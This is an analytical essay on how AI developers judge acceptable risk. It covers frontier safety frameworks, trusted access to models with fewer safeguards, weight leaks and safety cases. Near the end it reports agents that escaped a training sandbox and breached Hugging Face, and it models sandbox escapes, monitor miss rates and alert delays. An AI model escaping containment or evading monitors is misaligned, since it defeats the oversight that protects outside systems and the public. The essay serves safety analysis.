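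Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, accept the comparison as a test but doubt that Anthropic passes it. Their paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, though the views are their own. They want developers to estimate the total risk an approach poses to society and halt it if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. To their knowledge, Anthropic had not published an estimate comparing the risk it creates with the risk it removes. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's influence on competitors outweighs the effect of adding another powerful developer to the race, which Amodei acknowledges.

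Even when the total is correct, the risks and benefits may be distributed unfairly. Suppose a project would save 100 lives on average, all among patients who can afford a new drug, and cause ten deaths on average among people who can't. The net gain is 90 lives, but the people who bear the risk get nothing in return, and nobody has asked for their consent. The developer may also earn a large profit. Van Lier and colleagues draw on the philosopher Behnam Taebi, who separates social acceptance from ethical acceptability. A company, a market or even a majority may accept a technology whose risks are still wrong to impose. Those affected may know too little to object, or have no realistic alternative.

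This objection is a reason to add conditions to the comparison, such as compensation for victims, a say for the people at risk, or a stricter limit for those who have no choice. It can't rule out every risk to people who don't benefit, because governments could then build hardly any roads or power stations. The HSE's upper limit for the public, for example, is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, who get wages and training in return for the risk and usually have more control over it.

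### Which tests the current rules use

Few rules use one of these tests alone. The table compares two European rules with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Rule | Who decides | What the decision depends on | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9(5) | The provider | Whether it judges the remaining risk acceptable, after reducing it as far as technically feasible | ALARP, but without an explicit allowance for cost |
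| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The developer that signs the code | Risk tiers and safety margins that the developer defines | A fixed limit that the developer sets for itself |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal group | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A judgement without a stated level, plus marginal risk |
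| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since version 3.0 | Anthropic | Its own assessment of the risk, and its position relative to competitors | Marginal risk, in decisions about whether to pause |

Article 9(5) covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. The Act doesn't cover systems built solely for scientific research. Once the duty applies, a provider will have to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then judge the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. The overall judgement matters because a system with 20 small hazards could pass 20 separate checks and still be too dangerous. Van Lier and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't fully settle which principles should decide what is acceptable.

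The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable general models to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter has a separate commitment on risk acceptance. For each serious risk, a developer defines measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The developer must allow a safety margin for errors and uncertainty, and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

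OpenAI's public summary of how it meets the code shows how much freedom this leaves. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second of three tiers when it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. As a safety margin, OpenAI has treated models as having reached a tier when it could not rule out that they had. It treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find ways to make the model do more. The company also records why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. A model that reaches the second tier can still be acceptable, but it needs stronger safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether those are enough. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of three of its four kinds of risk, but its summary doesn't state what probability would be too high to accept.

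### OpenAI and "sufficiently minimize"

In OpenAI's main test, to "minimize" a risk would mean making it as small as possible, as under ALARP, while "sufficiently" implies a level at which the company may stop. The Preparedness Framework doesn't state that level, but it does describe a procedure. Staff identify how a model could cause severe harm, match each way with safeguards, and write a report on how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, then recommends release, asks for more tests, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes. Senior management makes the final decision, and a committee of the board can review it.

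Competitors also come into the decision. The advisory group takes account of the risk from similar models that other companies have released. If a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if all of the following hold:

- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the competitor did.
- The change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
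- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's, and it shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are much stricter than a general appeal to marginal risk, and the public announcement would allow outsiders to object. But they still tie OpenAI's standards to those of a less careful company. If the competitor weakened its safeguards again, OpenAI could follow, as long as it kept its own safeguards slightly stronger and judged that the overall risk had hardly changed. The SaferAI researchers found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

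The 2025 framework is stricter about the most dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI calls "Critical". It requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, though someone must still decide what would meet that standard. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued to evaluate the model.

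The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in the same month that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was holding back another model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now asks for stronger evidence, but its test is still whether the protections are "sufficient", a term that is no better defined publicly than "sufficiently minimize" was.

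### Anthropic and the decision to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, weakened that commitment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that pauses no longer apply if Anthropic believes it has no lead over its competitors. These two conditions might lead to different decisions if Anthropic had a small lead in private but a competitor had already released a comparable model.

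Anthropic argues in its policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped and others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument combines marginal risk with a claim about benefits. It is reasonable if a pause would change little and Anthropic's research makes other companies' models safer. But every developer that believes it is more careful than its competitors can use the same argument, and if they all did, none of them would pause.

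The change also has a drawback that a calculation for a single model would leave out. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that people had relied on the earlier commitments and that breaking them makes future trust between companies and governments harder, though he credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. The new version also adds requirements to publish a safety roadmap and have outsiders review the company's risk reports, so others can check more of its reasoning, even though that reasoning binds the company less.

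Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 19 October the company removed an internal red-teaming goal that it said it had completed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the new roadmap also included plans for a policy on the speed of AI development.

On 30 November Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to develop new protections, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). This went further than a promise to pause only when it is ahead. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision more broadly, as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that he could extend the delay if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January.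 A developer can therefore be more cautious than its policy requires, but outsiders can't predict when it will do so because they don't know what would satisfy it. Amodei also proposes legislation that would include risk assessments and control the pace of development. A law that bound every company would remove the main reason for making a pause depend on competitors.

### Limited, justified and open to revision

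Van Lier and colleagues argue that designers can never fully align an autonomous robot with human values, partly because people disagree about values and change them over time. Some misbehaviour will therefore remain. In their view, it is acceptable only if the remaining risk is limited, somebody can publicly justify tolerating it, and people can revise their assessment later. This approach doesn't depend on choosing one of the four tests.

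A risk is limited when there are credible bounds on the harm. Relevant factors include probability and severity, the number and vulnerability of the people at risk, how long the effects last, whether they are reversible, what resources the system can use, and whether several minor risks could add up. Anyone justifying the risk has to consider who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress. The last condition exists because circumstances change. Van Lier and colleagues give the example of playground equipment that may have been safe when a council installed it but now burns children during hotter summers.

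One proposal would introduce robots in stages, first in organisations such as museums, hospitals and research institutes, and only later in private homes. Before a robot enters a new setting, experts in that setting list what could go wrong. They can accept the risk, reject the robot, or require changes that might make the risk acceptable. At every stage, the people in charge must be able to stop the rollout.

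Much of this restates the four tests. The call for credible bounds resembles a fixed limit without a figure, and the duty to contain risks "as far as reasonably possible" is close to ALARP. The concern about small risks adding up addresses the weakness of the marginal risk test, and the questions about who bears the risk address the main objection to weighing it against benefits. The requirement to keep the assessment open to revision adds the most, because the four tests don't themselves oblige anyone to reassess the risk. A fixed limit, an ALARP calculation or a comparison with competitors could be correct on the day of a decision and wrong six months later.

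That requirement separates research projects that might otherwise look equally safe. Suppose a university runs an AI agent on ten isolated computers, another group publishes the agent's weights for researchers to download, and both estimate the same small chance of serious harm. If they later find that they underestimated the agent, both can revise their estimates. The university can also switch off its computers, but the other group can't recall the copies. Van Lier and colleagues ask only that the assessment remain modifiable, but a new assessment is of little use if nobody can act on it. Applied strictly, their condition would require much stronger evidence before an irreversible release.

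The proposal doesn't specify how small a risk must be, so two groups of experts could follow it faithfully and disagree about the same robot. Van Lier and colleagues object that, in attempts at alignment, nobody has clear authority to choose a robot's values, but their own proposal raises the same problem because somebody must choose the experts who judge the robot's risks. Limiting each decision to one setting makes this easier, because a hospital can identify its patients and staff more readily than a developer can identify everyone affected by a general-purpose model. Van Lier and colleagues wrote about robots and don't say how their proposal would change for systems based on language models.

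### Should developers state a number?

Collman and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of five developers and found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or planned to quantify its estimates. They reviewed versions dated up to March 2025, and OpenAI's was from December 2023. OpenAI's 2025 version requires staff to assess the residual risk but still gives no acceptable level.

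The SaferAI researchers reached a similar conclusion by scoring 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn mainly from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No developer expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity or described a process for setting it. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a developer could have stricter limits in private. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall.

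A developer could reply that any number it gave would be made up, and that a made-up number is worse than none because readers would mistake it for a measurement. The SaferAI researchers' work gives this some support. They found that a developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that companies could borrow good governance from older industries, but that the methods for setting and measuring a tolerable AI risk may not exist yet.

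Collman and colleagues think a developer whose estimate is a guess should still publish it, with its uncertainty, and update it later. They expect critics to attack the numbers and see that as much of the reason to publish them. They point to NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt.

NASA's history supports both sides of the debate over putting numbers on risk. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers' figure gave a false impression of safety, as opponents of invented numbers would expect. But after the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman could show that the figure was absurd by pointing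 out that it implied a shuttle could fly every day for 300 years with only one loss. He could not have done this with a statement that NASA had sufficiently minimised the risk.

Developers could also publish limits on things they can already measure. The SaferAI researchers suggest a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, such as 1%, and found no developer with a precise public threshold of this kind for its safeguards. Developers could also set a minimum number of hours that experts must need to defeat a classifier. OpenAI already says that it identifies a threshold of effectiveness for each safeguard it selects. It could publish those thresholds without inventing a probability of catastrophe, but it would still have to explain why meeting them leaves a tolerable risk.

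## Why research is allowed to carry more risk

A threshold that suits the public may be too strict for a laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer vetted researchers models that refuse less than the ones they sell to everybody else. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company admits that models with reduced safeguards "carry risks beyond standard model usage". The argument for accepting that extra risk has four premises:

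1. The research produces knowledge that lowers later risk, or brings other large benefits.
2. Researchers can't do it with the full safeguards in place.
3. The users are fewer and better known than the public.
4. Other controls replace the safeguards that the developer removes.

If all four hold, the argument goes, a higher residual risk per user is justified.

A research model can pose more risk per user than a public model but less risk in total, because it has far fewer users. Suppose ten million people use a public model and one in a million of them tries to cause serious harm each year. That makes ten attempts, and if the safeguards let 1% succeed, the average is 0.1 serious harms a year. Now suppose 10,000 researchers use a version without safeguards, on which half of all attempts succeed. If the same share of them are malicious, the average is 0.005 a year. Each researcher poses 50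 times the risk of a member of the public, but the researchers together pose a twentieth of the public model's risk. The research still adds to the risk from the public model, so its benefits have to be worth the added risk.

### What the research is worth

The argument is strongest when the research lowers the same risk that the access raises. OpenAI used GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security tasks, to examine V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could have combined. OpenAI's researchers checked the flaws and reported them to Google. OpenAI describes one of them, a high-severity flaw that Google has since fixed.

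Such research can also raise the risk for a while. OpenAI says the model found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges. The company says it was still working with others to disclose and repair them. Until they are repaired, a list of the flaws would be very useful to a criminal. The research lowers the risk only if the flaws are repaired before someone steals the list or finds them independently.

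In biology, most of the promised benefits are in medicine. For *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic had its restricted model Claude Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to targets in the body, and two outside organisations tested the designs. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. A protein that binds well is the first step towards many drugs, but OpenAI says it usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from finding a target to regulatory approval in the United States. The benefits are therefore distant and uncertain, while the risk of misuse begins as soon as researchers get access.

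Work on biological defence comes closer to lowering the risk it creates. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes access for government and allied teams working on early warning of outbreaks, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. According to *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI expects its partnerships to produce evidence of how AI can help, so the size of this benefit was still a forecast when the programme began.

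The companies chose these examples themselves, and they sell the models. A fairer measure of the benefit is how much more researchers achieve with special access than they would without it. On OpenAI's own test of reasoning about real laboratory protocols, the restricted GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. A gain of seven points could save a laboratory a lot of time, but the ordinary model already had most of the ability this test measures.

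### Whether safeguards prevent the work

Standard safeguards block some security research. OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). GPT‑5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, completed 1.5% of the requests, while GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95%. A team that tests its employer's defences by attacking them could do very little of that work with the general model.

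Researchers have complained about such restrictions. Many cyber defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, AI researchers objected that it sent questions in some areas, including biological and chemical research, to an earlier model, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported. In its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, OpenAI tells people who think it banned them because of their research that researchers must still follow its usage policies.

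Some of the people affected still support the restrictions. James Diggans, who oversees policy and biosecurity at the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, called them frustrating but "the right thing to do" in Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*. Neither he nor the critics quantify how much research the safeguards have delayed or prevented.

Developers can answer part of the complaint by making the safeguards more precise, which helps everybody and needs no vetting. By September, harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology triggered Anthropic's biology safeguards 85% less often. Anthropic had also begun to let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them, and expected about 60% fewer interruptions per session from its cyber safeguards. A company that only wanted to find flaws in its own code might have needed special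 access in June but not in September. Questions about life sciences research and development still went to a less capable model.

Special access may also be unnecessary for work that sounds dangerous. GPT‑5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT‑5.6‑Cyber on OpenAI's test of finding flaws and reporting them well. OpenAI attributes the difference to the cyber model's sometimes shorter and less detailed reports. A laboratory that only does this kind of work has little reason to ask for the more dangerous model. The need for reduced safeguards depends on the particular task, so doing security research is not enough to justify them.

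### What research ethics requires

American rules for research on people require similar reasoning. Under the Common Rule, at 45 CFR 46.111, an institutional review board (an ethics committee) may approve a study only if the researchers minimise the risks to participants. The remaining risks must also be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, which include the importance of the knowledge. The board must therefore reject even a study that might cure a disease if the researchers could learn the same thing more safely. Under the same rule, a laboratory would be refused an unrestricted AI model if it could answer its question with an ordinary one, however valuable the answer.

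Review boards are also more independent than the people who approve access to AI models. A board must have at least one member from outside the institution, and nobody with a conflict of interest may take part in a review. OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves who may use most of their restricted models, and they charge for access.

The largest difference is consent. A volunteer in a drug trial is told about the risks and can refuse or leave at any time, but someone who falls ill because a stranger misused a biology model never had those choices. The Common Rule offers little guidance on this because it protects the people being studied and excludes the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge from the research risks that boards consider. A board could therefore follow the rule without ever asking whether a study's results would help somebody build a weapon.

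Ethicists sometimes consider risks to bystanders. In 2017 a panel advising American health researchers concluded that it was too early to deliberately infect volunteers with Zika virus, partly because the volunteers might pass it to sexual partners and, through them, to unborn children. The volunteers' consent could not cover those people. The same reasoning implies that AI researchers' willingness to accept a risk does very little to justify exposing the public to it, though it would not forbid all such research.

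Rules for dual-use biology are a closer match, since they concern harm to outsiders. In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for funding research expected to create or use more dangerous versions of potential pandemic pathogens. Such research could be funded only if independent experts found it scientifically sound, its potential benefits to society justified its risks, and no safer method could answer the question equally well. The scientists and their institution also had to show they could do the work safely.

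These conditions resemble the premises of the AI argument, but officials applied them to each project before funding it. A company that joins a trusted-access programme usually gets approval for a broad kind of work and then chooses its own projects. Some schemes, however, review individual projects. Anthropic checks for biosecurity concerns in applications for its free research credits, and OpenAI limits customers of one biology programme to the uses described in their application.

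A government can also lose confidence in this kind of review, as happened in biology. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to rewrite a broader policy that was about to take effect and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities.

### Who gets access and what replaces the safeguards

OpenAI judges applicants for GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, on whether their research has a clear public benefit, whether they have good governance and safety oversight, and whether they can restrict access to approved users. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now describes two tiers of access. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while the Research tier gives access to newer models for frontier biology and requires a further review.

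OpenAI says the Blue tier of Daybreak, its security programme, reduces refusals on several general models for defensive work, while the Red tier adds specialised models for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. The Blue tier changes much less than the Red tier. In OpenAI's August test, GPT‑5.6 Sol with Blue access completed only 2% of the advanced requests, half a percentage point more than without it.

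Anthropic sells one model under two names. Claude Fable is available to everyone, and Claude Mythos is the same model with safeguards lifted in some areds for vetted users. Anthropic first shared Mythos through Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published when the company widened the project, says that Anthropic had not yet developed strong enough protection against misuse of the model's cyber abilities and that, as far as it knew, neither had any other developer. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards, alongside Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. It has since opened Mythos to more applicants through one scheme for the life sciences and another for security. *Cyber Verification Program* lists the security scheme's three tiers.

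| Programme | Who can apply | What they get | What replaces the missing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with business agreements, and laboratories at US universities | Help with advanced biology | Review of the applicant, monitoring and security requirements |
| Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals in defensive work | Identity checks and monitoring, plus a physical security key for individuals |
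| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cyber models | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Fewer blocks on defensive work | Identity checks and stricter login rules |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Background checks, controlled devices and a limit of 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing of critical systems such as power grids | The Red Team controls, managed devices, a limit of 25 users and review with the US government |
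| Anthropic life sciences programme | Life sciences professionals | Mythos for professional research and development | Vetting, with all other safeguards still in place |

None of these programmes removes every safeguard. GPT-Rosalind is trained to refuse requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and Anthropic forbids activities such as extortion and physical damage in every tier of its security programme.

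The replacement controls work differently from the safeguards they replace. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained that model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and treats restricted access as the primary safeguard. For its widely available models, OpenAI uses automated monitors that block unsafe answers as the model writes them, but it chose not to use them here. Instead, automated classifiers and, in some cases, specialists look for signs of misuse. OpenAI can then ask for an explanation, restrict the customer or end its access, but the user may already have read the answer. Unlike blocking, monitoring after the fact works mainly on people who care about being caught.

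That is probably enough for most vetted scientists, because they have careers to lose. But knowing who someone is does not reveal what they intend. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. A later National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, the attacker had already passed security checks at least as demanding as those for access to an AI model.

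Some replacement controls also rely on customers to report truthfully. Anthropic's software can count the users in a restricted workspace and suspend the special access if an organisation exceeds its limit. But Anthropic only asks the organisation to attest that it carries out background checks, so a careless customer could neglect them without Anthropic noticing.

Monitoring also depends on records. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic keeps data for safety monitoring for 30 days by default. Some security customers with an existing exemption may use the model without any retention until Anthropic introduces a system that keeps the records on customers' own servers. In the meantime, investigators would have less to examine if they suspected one of those customers.

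Vetting a researcher does not protect against a model that misbehaves on its own. OpenAI lists both misalignment and misuse among the risks of reduced safeguards. It strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use a setting that checks an AI agent's riskier actions before they happen, and advises them to run security work in isolated environments, away from the open internet. These are only recommendations, so a trustworthy customer who ignored them could still let an agent damage someone else's computers.

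### Releases that nobody can recall

Everything in the table depends on the model staying on a server that the developer or its cloud partner controls. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations after the US government lifted export controls on it. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw it this way.

OpenAI tried to keep some of that control in 2019 by releasing a model in stages. In February it announced GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to write fake news, spam and impersonations. It published only the smallest of four versions at first, then larger ones in May, August and November. Between releases, OpenAI and its research partners looked for misuse, and it could still withhold the remaining versions. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That may be because the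 delay gave people time to prepare, or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Two computer science graduates had published their own version of the full-size model in August, so withholding the original would soon have achieved little.

Meta relied on a research-only licence for LLaMA, a family of language models it announced in February 2023. Researchers at universities, public bodies and companies could apply for the weights if they agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum, and copies spread quickly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but by March hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

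A leak of weights is worse than the misuse of one account because it gives the whole model to everyone. Suppose a developer sends weights to 1,000 approved researchers, each of whom has a 0.1% chance of leaking them. The chance that at least one leaks them is about 63%. If the model stays on the developer's server, one careless researcher exposes one account, which the developer can close. The number of approved users therefore matters much more when each gets a copy.

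Research-only licences still restrain people with something to lose. Less than two weeks after LLaMA leaked, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a chatbot built on it, and limited it to academic use, citing Meta's licence as one reason. A licence may keep a company from selling a product, but an anonymous person who wants to cause harm has little reason to obey it. Someone who downloaded a leaked copy of LLaMA had never agreed to the licence, and it was unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. In July 2023, Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available for most commercial uses.

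The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, and its partners tried to reduce the hazard itself when they built Evo 2, a model of DNA. They released it in February 2025 with its weights, code and training data, but left out of that data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. In their tests, the model did poorly on such viruses, as they had intended. The exclusion left much of the scientific value intact, because viruses that infect bacteria stayed in the data. Scientists later used Evo models to design 16 working viruses of this kind, an early step towards treatments for infections that resist antibiotics.

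Excluding data from training probably stops a casual user, but someone with the right data and expertise could weaken this safeguard by modifying the model. Researchers at Scale found, partly through tests on Evo 2, that further training can restore excluded knowledge. They also saw signs that the original Evo 2 had kept some relevant knowledge despite the filtering. James Black and colleagues reported in 2025 that further training improved Evo 2's performance on viruses that infect humans, including some that were not in the added data. Both groups measured how well the model predicts or analyses sequences, which is much easier than making a working virus.

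Once a model's weights are public, its users are no longer few or well known, and the developer can't make up for missing safeguards by monitoring or vetting them. The developer must therefore justify an open research release by the value of the research and by how little danger remains in the model itself. Evo 2's developers could do so with some evidence, whereas Meta had assumed that it would know who was using LLaMA.

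### The stolen account

If a thief takes over a vetted biologist's account, the developer's checks on the biologist's identity, employer and purpose no longer apply to the person using it. This is a common-cause failure, because one stolen login defeats several controls at once.

In the earlier example, 10,000 researchers caused an average of 0.005 serious harms a year. If a hostile person took over one of their accounts each year and caused serious harm half the time, the average would rise to about 0.5, five times the figure for the public model. The research version would match the public model's risk if hostile people took over only about one account in 50,000 each year. Thieves also have more reason to target research accounts than ordinary ones, because research accounts give them more access.

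Both companies have tightened their login rules. Individuals in Daybreak need a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. Anthropic limited the digital keys that programs use in its Defense tier to seven days, and planned to stop allowing them from 15 December 2026. A thief who copied a seven-day key at a random moment would have an average of three and a half days to use it, which may be more than enough to ask a few dangerous questions. Neither measure stops a thief who controls a logged-in researcher's computer.

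OpenAI's biology terms also make most customers cover OpenAI's costs if other people bring claims over misuse of the customer's login. This gives a university a good reason to protect its accounts, but it doesn't help victims until after they are harmed. A safeguard that doesn't depend on who is asking is more useful against someone who steals a login. GPT-Rosalind's training to refuse weapons requests is one such safeguard, and a classifier that blocked those requests as they arrived would be another. A laboratory doing legitimate work would lose very little from either.

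### The researcher without an institution

Independent researchers can apply, with identity checks, for Daybreak Blue or for Anthropic's Defense Access, which is offered to bug bounty hunters and open-source maintainers. Neither company lets individuals apply for its more advanced security tiers. A small security firm without the usual accreditations can apply to Anthropic's Red Team tier if it has at least two certified testers and has been registered as a business for at least a year.

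Biologists without an employer have even fewer options. GPT-Rosalind is for organisations, and only the head of a laboratory at an American university can apply through the academic route. Schemes that only make ordinary models cheaper have similar limits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* requires a faculty or postdoctoral post and a publication in the past three years, and the discounted plan in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* is for people who lead a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution. But any researcher can apply for Anthropic's research credits.

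An institution can check a researcher's background, manage their computer, notice odd behaviour and answer for what they do. Independent researchers may be just as honest and skilled, but a developer has less evidence of it and fewer people to call if something goes wrong. Excluding them is therefore reasonable for the most dangerous capabilities. The drawback is that researchers with no ties to a large company or university may be the most willing to publish an unwelcome finding about a developer's model.

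A developer could reduce that drawback by reviewing the project as well as the researcher. An independent researcher could describe one experiment, run it on the developer's servers while a university colleague watches, and lose access when it ends. The developer would then need to trust the researcher only for a few weeks and with a known set of questions, which is much easier than trusting them with a general-purpose account.

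### When product training counts as research

The argument for allowing research more risk depends on what the work produces. Developers often describe training their next commercial model as research, and in one sense it is, because nobody fully knows how the system behaves. But a company could use the word to claim the risk tolerance that a vaccine study deserves for a project whose main result is a better product.

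The Common Rule offers a useful test by defining research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An experiment on why models deceive their users would qualify if the company published what it found. A training run meant only to make a model better at writing advertisements would not. Many runs serve both purposes, since a company may learn something important about safety while improving a product, and the commercial purpose doesn't make that knowledge worthless.

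It helps to judge the parts of such a run separately. Staff may need to switch off a model's refusals temporarily to measure what it can do without them, and the result can help protect the public later. Giving the same model live internet access so that training finishes sooner is a commercial choice, even if the same team makes it. In both cases the staff are few and the company knows them well, but during training the model may take millions of actions that no employee reads, so vetting the staff controls only a small part of the risk.

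A developer that wants to be allowed more risk in a training run could state beforehand what question the run will answer, why a safer run would not answer it, and which outsiders will see the result. If it can't name a question, it should meet the same limits on risk as any other company building a product.

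## Safety cases, the structured argument that risk is low enough

A developer that wants to run a risky experiment can write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what evidence supports that view. Engineers call such a document a safety case. It has five parts:

- The claim is what the authors want the reader to accept, such as "this test is very unlikely to damage any outside computer".
- The context is the system, place, users and period that the claim covers.
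- The evidence includes test results, inspection records and calculations.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.
- The assumptions are statements that the authors rely on but do not prove.

Safety case authors sometimes leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found an AI safety case template that supports the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" with evidence alone. If the evidence is that a model failed 50 hacking tests, the reader still needs a reason to think it would also fail to hack a real company when given more time and better tools. Many engineers diagram the argument, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

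### A safety case for a test without refusals

Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company trains a version of each production model that refuses less and uses it to measure dangerous capabilities.

Suppose a laboratory wants to spend two weeks measuring how well an AI model can attack computers. It runs the model on servers with no internet connection, and a monitor checks everything the model does. Before starting, the laboratory sets an acceptance criterion: the chance that the test leads to a break-in of any outside computer must be below 0.1%. The safety case claims that the test meets this criterion, and its context is one version of the model, ten named staff and two weeks. The laboratory argues that a break-in could happen in only three ways, so it estimates the chance of each and adds them up.

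| How a break-in could happen | Estimated chance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model escapes and nobody stops it in time | 1% × 5% = 0.05% | Red-teamers' attempts to escape, and 60 simulated escapes, of which the monitor missed three |
| One configuration error disables the sandbox and the monitor | 0.02% | Records of past errors, and staff judgement |
| A member of staff takes an attack tool out of the laboratory | 0.01% | Staff judgement |

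The residual risk totals 0.08%, just below the limit. But three misses in 60 are also compatible with a true miss rate of about 12%, which would raise the total to 0.15%. The laboratory could cut the test to one week. If that halves the chance of an escape, the more cautious total falls to 0.09%.

OpenAI has collected evidence about how fast its monitoring works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Once staff decide to act, a central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家.

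These figures support a claim that staff could stop a slow attack, but they are weaker evidence that staff could stop a fast one. Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and expected its teams to pause the activity if they could not identify a false alarm within another 30 minutes. A model could do a lot of damage in that hour. OpenAI also built the new system after studying the incident it replayed, so the system may be slower to detect an unfamiliar kind of escape.

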